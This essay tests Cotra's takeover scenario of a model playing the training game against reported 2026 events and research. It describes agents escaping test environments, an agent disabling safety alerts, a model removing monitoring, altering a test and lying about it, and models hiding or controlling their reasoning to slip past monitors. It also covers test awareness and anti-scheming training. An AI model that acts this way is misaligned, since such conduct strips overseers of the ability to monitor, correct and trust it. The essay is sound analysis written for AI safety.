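Cotra didn't think that making Alex's story more realistic would change her high-level conclusions unless it changed one of her three assumptions. Her argument does need little or nothing from most of the simplifications:

| Simplification | What the argument needs from it |
|---|---|
| Magma trains Alex from scratch in one run | Nothing |
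| There is a clean break between the lab and deployment | Alex can eventually act on the outside world |
| AI hasn't yet changed the world when Magma deploys Alex | Nothing |
| Alex is one general scientist | A single model that has broad knowledge and can plan |
| Alex sees a screen and presses keys | Flexible inputs and outputs |
| Alex is a recurrent network with a memory store | Useful memory over many steps |

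### How the model reaches the world

Developers often build on models they already have. DeepSeek did this with R1, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes a version of Gemini 2.5 with additional RL for multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. No step of the argument requires developers to train each model from scratch, and reusing old models could strengthen one step. Cotra notes that a model with aims beyond its current task has a reason to earn high reward, because doing so will probably lead to more models like it in the future. That reason is stronger if developers build the next model from a copy of this one.

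The lab and deployment turned out not to be cleanly separated. OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing, and Gemini models escaped a test environment and hacked three companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Companies also give models real work before releasing them widely. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* describes Google engineers using Argon, introduced in September 2026, to debug programs and move large codebases. A team of Argon agents also found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres.

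Outsiders can't tell how much such work feeds back into training. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scores Google zero on disclosing which product-usage data goes into its models. The takeover argument requires Alex to reach the outside world at some point, and a lab that isn't fully isolated only makes that happen sooner.

The evidence on whether AI has already sped up AI research differs by company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although models were automating parts of it. METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Cotra thought such an early speed-up would complicate the analysis, but wasn't convinced it would make the situation much safer.

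The argument does rely on Alex being one general model, since a narrow one might know too little to play the training game. AI development has so far stayed close to this assumption. Google offers Argon for software, finance, law and cybersecurity, and its quantum-computing researchers also use it. A specialised version such as Deep Think starts as a general model and gets further training, much as copies of Alex do.

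### Alex's architecture

Some real systems can work through a screen and keyboard, as Alex does. Agents can also run commands directly, and the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a model that can process up to three hours of video. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 includes safety tests of both computer use and coding.

In the *Appendices*, Cotra also sketches a network for Alex. At each timestep, it receives three things:

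- an image of the screen
- its "hidden state", a set of numbers carried over from the previous timestep
- any memories that it has fetched from a database

Alex produces an action, instructions for storing and fetching memories, and predictions of the next observation and the final reward. Magma empties the memory database at the start of every episode, so each copy of Alex begins without personal experience. Alex can also keep notes in ordinary documents, as a person would.

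Cotra chose a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state to itself from one step to the next, because it was easier to picture. The leading language models of 2022 were already transformers, which use a stretch of earlier text instead. She wrote that none of her basic points depended on the choice of network.

She said her arguments rely on two more general properties: flexible inputs and outputs, and useful memory over many timesteps. Without them, Alex could hardly transform science, and for the same reason it would be much less dangerous.

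Both properties are common in 2026. Argon can produce up to a million tokens in one run, up from 64,000. Kumari (2026), in *From coding to cyber defence*, explains that this lets it keep using earlier information and decisions throughout a long task. If a token averages four characters, a million tokens would take about four million keystrokes, roughly the scale Cotra had in mind for Alex's longest episodes. The limit applies to the finished model, though, and Google may have trained it on much shorter tasks.

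In Cotra's sketch, Alex practises predicting its final reward at every timestep, which directly trains it to think about how Magma will score it. This detail would have helped her argument, but DeepSeek's group-relative method includes no such exercise, because it compares a model's answers with one another. The argument is only slightly weaker without the exercise, since a model can also learn about graders from its training text and the scores it receives.

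### Would a more realistic story end differently?

Cotra claims that adding realistic details wouldn't change her conclusions, but her claim covers only companies that make no more than a naive safety effort. A company that releases its models gradually, notices a dangerous tendency in an early one and responds well is doing more than that. More realistic details could therefore make takeover much less likely without contradicting her.

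She also admits that speed makes the story "significantly scarier" than her mainline view, because researchers have less time to develop safer training or experiment on weaker models. So at least one of her simplifications affects how likely disaster is, even if it doesn't affect the incentive to play the training game.

Gradual deployment is the clearest example. Google gave Argon first to a group of trusted cybersecurity specialists and used their feedback to revise its safeguards. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that wider release had to wait until Google finished testing with US government agencies and a small group of partners. Each stage lets Google look for faults while few people depend on the model.

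If each of five stages had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a dangerous tendency, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. But the stages might not be independent. A model that knows it couldn't yet take over has no reason to try at any stage, so it could pass all five.

Companies have seen warning signs from models that were nowhere near able to seize control. *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech news report from SMARTmania, describes two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026. In one, a researcher asked an agent to turn staff comments into test tasks and told it not to send anything. Much later in the same conversation, the agent applied that instruction to the safety team's automatic alerts and had them switched off. The monitor kept recording, but nobody received its alerts.

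Three days later, a developer asked GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading model, to copy a procedure from a reference program that had no monitoring. Astra removed the monitoring from the developer's program and replaced a test that checked for it. When the developer asked whether it had done this, Astra falsely said no.

OpenAI now uses a review tool to block attempts to turn off monitoring. In Cotra's story, Magma instead gives a failed attempt a large negative reward, which may teach Alex to wait for a better chance. A block can stop the action without teaching the model anything, as long as OpenAI doesn't also train on the blocked attempts. But the company admits it has no satisfying explanation for what the agents did, so it can't be sure it has dealt with the cause.

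Warnings can also affect companies that didn't cause them. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that after OpenAI's models had reached the open internet, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising stronger internal controls and better monitoring. Cotra would probably reply that competition makes such promises hard to keep, since a rival may release a similar model if a company holds its own back.

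Gradual deployment doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward, but it makes a naive safety effort less likely to last, because companies see evidence of trouble while they can still respond. Any estimate of the actual chance of takeover based on Cotra's argument has to account for this.

### Can nearly equal models supervise one another?

Cotra had doubts about her most important exception, supervision by models almost as capable as Alex. One was that the plan needs very capable supervisors, so developers might have only a short time to make it work before models became too capable to control.

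Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on a combined index of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to Engadget, so a developer could now in principle use one company's model to supervise another's.

Encouraging early results suggested that a supervisor might not even need to be as capable as the model it supervises. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) used GPT-4o to watch o3-mini, a stronger model, for cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o did this effectively by reading the reasoning that o3-mini wrote before it acted. Monitors that read this reasoning could do far better than monitors that saw only the actions and outputs.

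A later test had the opposite result. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which its close relative GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it could read only the actions, and 51 per cent when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many records the comparison used or explained why the monitor did worse. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the monitor accepted.

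A high average catch rate would not deter a model that could tell which violations its supervisor tends to miss, because the model would commit only those. In the earlier invented example, honesty earned more reward than deception whenever evaluators caught over a third of deceptions. Even at the worse figure, where the supervisor misses 51 per cent of violations, the average catch rate of 49 per cent is above that threshold.

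The institute was concerned that models from the same family may have the same blind spots. Suppose a second supervisor also misses 19 per cent of violations. The two together miss only 3.6 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but if they miss exactly the same cases, the second catches nothing new. So a slightly weaker model from another company might be more useful than an equally capable one from the same family.

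Commercial secrecy hinders this. OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and the institute objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Cotra expected a working plan to be hard to find, and on this evidence she was right, but she would have had no reason to foresee this obstacle.

### Models that reason in writing

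The recipe doesn't account for models writing out long chains of reasoning that people can read. Cotra expected researchers to have to work out a model's thoughts from its internal computation, but modern reasoning models write out many of their intermediate steps before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought.

Written reasoning is directly relevant to detecting the training game. Models with different motives can behave identically in the lab, but their written reasoning sometimes shows why they behaved as they did.

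Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes an example from a test in which Argon considered a "compiler hijack" but decided against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". An evaluator who saw only Argon's actions would have recorded good behaviour. Its reasoning suggests that it was at least partly trying to avoid a bad reputation, and that motive might not restrain it if it expected to go undetected.

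After an incident, written reasoning also helps people work out what happened. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

This raises the chance of getting caught, which in Cotra's terms makes fewer deceptions worthwhile, but it doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. It also lets researchers study the motives behind behaviour that looks good, which she had expected to be very hard.

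However, a model's chain of thought is an incomplete record of its reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39 per cent, Exame reports. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the score is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't considering it.

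### Why readable reasoning may not last

Forty researchers from several leading companies warned in 2025 that there was "no guarantee that the current degree of visibility will persist", according to NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users*. They had good reason to worry, because several ordinary changes in training and design can unintentionally make a model's reasoning less informative.

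One danger is rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself. Google reported in October 2026 that it had accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the written reasoning in a small, non-product training run. Language about cheating became 61 per cent rarer, but signs of cheating increased by 26 per cent, and the share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent (quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

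Google says it avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. In Cotra's terms, this is harder than it sounds, because the obvious response to a bad thought, as to a bad action, is to train it out. A company that did so might be reassured when the bad thoughts disappeared, although it would mainly have taught the model not to write them down.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests from March 2026 in which researchers told models, for example, to reason about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3 per cent of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. OpenAI considered this a good sign, since a model that can't avoid a word probably can't disguise a plan either.

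Six months later, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Two earlier OpenAI models did so in 16.1 and 1.7 per cent of cases. These three figures are comparable with each other, but not directly with the March figure, which comes from longer reasoning, which is harder to control.

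A model that can disguise its reasoning isn't necessarily doing so. Inc. Russia, a business publication, describes an OpenAI study in which models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some tests. But Cotra's argument is about what training will favour once a model has this ability, so the rise from 1.7 to 60.9 per cent removes a safeguard even if Astra rarely uses the ability.

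More capable models may also need to write less. In some simulated attacks, Astra succeeded without any written reasoning, so a monitor could check only its actions. The OpenAI study attributes the general decline to design choices, training methods, efforts to save computing power and greater ability. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. A company that serves millions of users therefore has a commercial reason to choose the model that is harder to monitor.

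A change of architecture could hide even more of a model's reasoning. Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* explains a method called recurrent depth, in which a model processes a query several times without writing out each round. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had developed Astra using a technique that hides reasoning. According to Infobae, OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused" but gave no details.

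In Cotra's sketch, Alex is a recurrent network that carries its train of thought from one timestep to the next as numbers. A model that did most of its thinking this way would be more like Alex. The recurrence doesn't affect Alex's incentives, but it would greatly affect how easily anyone could catch Alex playing the training game.

Researchers would then need to interpret the numbers directly. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a tool Anthropic has built that translates a model's internal activity into English. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found signs in more than 5 per cent of cases that the model recognised a test. In most of these evaluations, the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned this. But the tool learns to write descriptions from which a second module can reconstruct the original numbers, and a description could be good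 enough for that without accurately describing what the model was thinking.

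## Did developers keep to the basic safety training that the scenario assumed?

Magma has no tools for reading Alex's thoughts. Under the assumption of naive safety effort, it judges Alex by its behaviour and repeats a routine that companies were already using on commercial models in 2022:

1. Evaluators reward helpful and ethical behaviour, and penalise harmful or deceptive behaviour.
2. Researchers watch for failures, such as deceptive answers to a certain kind of question.
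3. They change the training to remove the failure. They might add questions that tempt Alex to deceive people, add a wider range of questions that covers the problem indirectly, or tell evaluators to penalise deception more heavily.
4. They train Alex again and test it on tempting questions that they kept out of the training.
5. They keep watching in case the failure returns.

Cotra expected basic safety training to remove the great majority of ordinary faults, but finding no faults in tests could also mean that Alex, the scenario's model, had learned to anticipate the tests.

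### Why the basic measures don't end the game

In the *Appendices*, Cotra considers six measures Magma could use and explains why Alex would still gain from playing the training game under each.

| Measure | What Alex can still do |
|---|---|
| More careful and better-informed evaluators | Mislead the best evaluators that Magma can find |
| Clearer instructions, such as telling Alex to act as a very wise person would | Act the way ordinary people imagine a wise person would |
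| Required explanations or evidence | Offer whatever people find persuasive, in subjects without decisive proofs |
| More varied training | Look for clues about who is judging and whether the task is a trick |
| Adversarial training, with fake chances to misbehave and a penalty for taking them | Take chances that Magma couldn't have faked |
| Correcting the rewards for past misbehaviour | Avoid only what people might later discover |

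These measures do some good. Cotra accepts that fake opportunities would make Alex pass up some real ones, because it can't always tell them apart. With the numbers in the earlier example, deception would no longer be worthwhile once more than a third of the opportunities were fake.

But Magma can set only the kinds of traps it knows how to fake. Cotra's example is a security flaw that Alex recognises because it knows things about computer hardware that Magma's engineers don't, so Alex could be fairly confident that nobody had planted it. Real companies have plenty of flaws they don't know about. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems by November 2026. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called this scale representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

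### Training a model not to scheme

Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how well training can remove deception. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo presented the results in a late 2025 talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* He defines scheming as secretly pursuing misaligned goals, a broader definition than Carlsmith's. The models of the time couldn't carry out long secret plans, so the researchers measured covert actions, such as lying or hiding important information, in tasks of about five to ten steps.

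They started with o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI had already released, and wrote up to a page of principles. These told the model not to lie or deceive, to err on the side of caution and not to rationalise breaking a rule. The training used OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" method:

1. The model attempts each task with the principles in its prompt.
2. The researchers keep the attempts in which it behaves well and reasons from the principles.
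3. They train the model to imitate those attempts with the principles removed from the prompt, so it has to learn them.
4. They use RL on similar tasks and reward only the model's actions.

In some of the training tasks, the model can't finish the job without secretly breaking a rule, and it earns reward by refusing and reporting the problem. A model could score well on these by refusing everything, so the researchers added tasks that look almost the same but have an honest solution.

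They then tested the models in 26 other settings, which included opportunities for sabotage, deliberate underperformance, reward hacking and misrepresenting facts.

| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This is about a thirtyfold reduction, in settings much more varied than the training tasks. Six people spent several days reading the models' written reasoning and counted only cases in which the model clearly meant to deceive. Hobbhahn thought a looser count might double every figure, which would leave the ratio about the same.

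In some of the remaining failures, the model cited a principle and then lied anyway. Very rarely, it invented a principle that required it to lie.

Training with written principles is outside Cotra's baseline by her test of track record, because no company had trained a leading model this way by mid-2022, though her list of measures outside the baseline doesn't mention it. Most of the method still resembles her six measures, since it combines clear instructions with tempting situations and rewards for refusing. Choosing attempts by their reasoning goes further, because it is a mild form of feedback on the model's thoughts. The researchers didn't do this in the RL stage, to avoid teaching the model to fool whoever graded its reasoning.

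### Did the training remove the deception or hide it?

A model could pass all 26 tests by learning not to deceive people, or by learning to recognise tests of deception and behave well in them. After the training, o3 wrote in about 5 per cent of runs that someone was testing its honesty or alignment. This was roughly twice the rate before the training.

Recognising tests probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Suppose o3 still acted covertly 13 per cent of the time when it didn't recognise a test, and never when it did. To bring the overall rate down to 0.4 per cent, it would have to recognise 97 per cent of the tests, including any it recognised without saying so.

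Recognising a test does affect behaviour, though. The researchers took reasoning in which a model suspected a test, removed the suspicion and let the model continue. The rate of covert action rose from 13 to 24 per cent. When they inserted the suspicion into reasoning that lacked it, the rate fell from 24 to 18 per cent. Hobbhahn calls the first pair of figures test awareness, but they make sense only as rates of covert action. The model behaved somewhat better when it believed it was being tested, as Cotra's argument predicts, but that belief was far from its only reason to behave well.

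The same reduction would be much weaker evidence for a model that recognises most of its tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested in 54 per cent of runs on the strictest measure and 80 per cent on a looser one. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of its tests and never acts covertly in those. If it acts covertly in 13 per cent of the rest, its measured rate will be only 2.6 per cent, even if it has become no more honest. Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust the numbers for Sonnet 4.5.

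Ordinary RL for capability may increase this awareness more than anti-scheming training does. In an internal OpenAI model with no safety training, the awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between early and late points in a long RL run. In some settings, the late version searched for the grader's files before looking at the task.

The researchers also trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging GPT-5, which they hadn't seen and treated as hypothetical, and then gave o4-mini the anti-scheming training. The model became much less likely to attempt sabotage. When it did, it was more open about it, sometimes announcing the sabotage in advance and emailing people about it afterwards. This is an improvement, since people can respond to sabotage they know about. But the researchers could still find situations in which the model sabotaged GPT-5 secretly, so the training had weakened the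 goal without removing it.

Some of the benefit survived when the researchers trained a model further with RL on programming tasks, using more than 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training. The rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, still far below the rate before the anti-scheming training. The share of cases in which the model cited the principles fell from 81.5 to 65.8 per cent.

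Alex would be a harder case than any of these models. The researchers didn't tell o3 or o4-mini to resist the training, and neither model was able to pursue a coherent plan across many tasks. Hobbhahn expects more trouble with models that are already highly aware of their situation when anti-scheming training begins. Such a model could work out what the training is for and give the answers it rewards, and RL would then reinforce that reasoning.

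Hobbhahn thinks scheming comes from RL itself. If cheating is the best way to earn the reward for a task, and another grader penalises dishonesty, enough training will teach the model to cheat in ways that the other grader doesn't notice. This is close to Cotra's argument, but Hobbhahn wants researchers to vary the share of these flawed tasks and measure how many it takes to produce a schemer.

The experiment is good evidence that training can greatly reduce deception in models of o3's ability, at least in short tasks. It also makes Cotra's conclusion look less inevitable, because the models learned a rule against covert action and applied it in many new situations. It is much weaker evidence about Alex, since a model that recognises nearly all of its tests could get the same scores by behaving well only when tested.

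### What do companies do beyond the baseline?

Companies now use several measures that Cotra placed outside the baseline, but mostly to assess a model or contain it.

| Measure | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training on written principles | OpenAI's deliberative alignment | How the model behaves |
| Study of a model's internal activity | Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | What the company knows about a finished model |
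| Tests for hidden goals | The goal planted in o4-mini | What researchers know about a training method |
| Automated supervision | Tools that raise an alarm or block an action | How far a model gets before something stops it |
| Tighter computer security | Less access to the internet from training systems | What the model can reach |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the new supervision at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's tools are designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's system scans a model's actions while it works. If the model seems to be trying to escape or exploit its test environment, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

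Cotra listed better security as a way to keep a moderately powerful model away from its own rewards. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026 and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It has also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur says these are meant to stop hackers from stealing the models and the technology behind them, so they may do less against a model already inside.

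Studying a model's internals is still a limited safeguard. Amodei wrote in his September essay that "we still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Anthropic did use such methods on Sonnet 4.5, altering its internal activity to see how its behaviour changed. This can show researchers whether the model's good behaviour depends on believing it is being tested, but it doesn't make the model more honest.

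If a company retrains a model until a scan of its internals finds nothing, the scan becomes part of the training as well as an assessment. As with penalties on written reasoning, this may just teach the model to hide its deception. If the company withholds the model instead, the scan continues to provide reliable evidence for longer.

Cotra also suggested getting help with alignment from models that people can still control. According to Hobbhahn, all the leading companies plan to hand much of their alignment research to AI in some form. He therefore worries most about scheming in models that do AI research, because they could sabotage the work meant to detect it.

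Outside testing goes beyond Magma's routine, though it may have little effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that the major companies already test models before release and let third parties do so too, but he doubts a bad result would stop a release. He also thinks evaluators working inside the companies haven't received the full employee-like access they were promised.

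The test for this forecast was whether any of the three leading companies had trained a leading model with feedback on its internal computation, or with supervision that models reliably can't fool. The published descriptions of deliberative alignment and of Anthropic's recent safety work include neither, but companies may not publish everything they do, so the result is undecided. Public evidence suggests that safety training is still fairly close to Cotra's baseline. For example, Anthropic's plans for its next model include better RL environments and better pretraining data for alignment, which is what Magma would do after finding a fault.

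Developers' attitudes have changed more than their training methods. Cotra defined naive safety effort partly as a lack of special vigilance about takeover, which no longer describes Anthropic. Amodei has said he worries that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

### Did companies keep racing?

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training after the incidents of summer 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause model training. Nolan says the pause lasted two weeks and covered only some of the training. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.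 Both companies partly blamed their RL environments.

The incidents also led 1,224 employees of leading AI companies to ask the US government for help, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

They wanted it to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needed them later. In their letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they explain that no company does this alone because each is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

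Developers kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In at least one exception, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The summer pauses responded to failures people had already noticed, as in Magma's routine, whereas this delay came before any failure of the new model. Anthropic will also wait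 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

The six-week delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities by very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run is on hold.

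The 14-day rule could matter more if Anthropic followed it for every new model. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped slowing down could gain an extra year or two.

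These estimates depend on a model of how AI research speeds up, which nobody can check against past cases. The delay is also hard for outsiders to check. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. But the blogger believes Anthropic did postpone something, because the company also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

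Cotra's "racing forward" assumption, that companies don't stop before their models could defeat all of humanity, has held up fairly well as a description. A pause of a few weeks wouldn't contradict it, because a company could still reach that point afterward. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress a good deal.

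### How much depends on these assumptions?

The claim that takeover is more likely than not depends on both assumptions. If companies don't race forward, they may stop before any model is able to take over. If they make more than a naive safety effort, they may find training that makes honesty the best strategy for a model, or catch a dangerous model before they deploy it. The assumption that HFDT scales far can't support the claim without the other two.

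The earlier steps depend on them much less. A model can learn about its training whether or not the company is careful, and it can gain from deception wherever the company's checks have predictable gaps. OpenAI's models learned to reason about their graders while the company was investing in safety research.

Cotra's conditional claim doesn't apply to companies that pause in time or go well beyond naive safety effort, so such companies don't refute it. They aren't necessarily safe, though, because a company could adopt every measure in the table above and still train a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

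Competition may also bring the scenario back. According to Mathur, Amodei noted that leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A company that took several six-week delays could lose its lead to a less careful rival, whose safety training would then matter more than the first company's.
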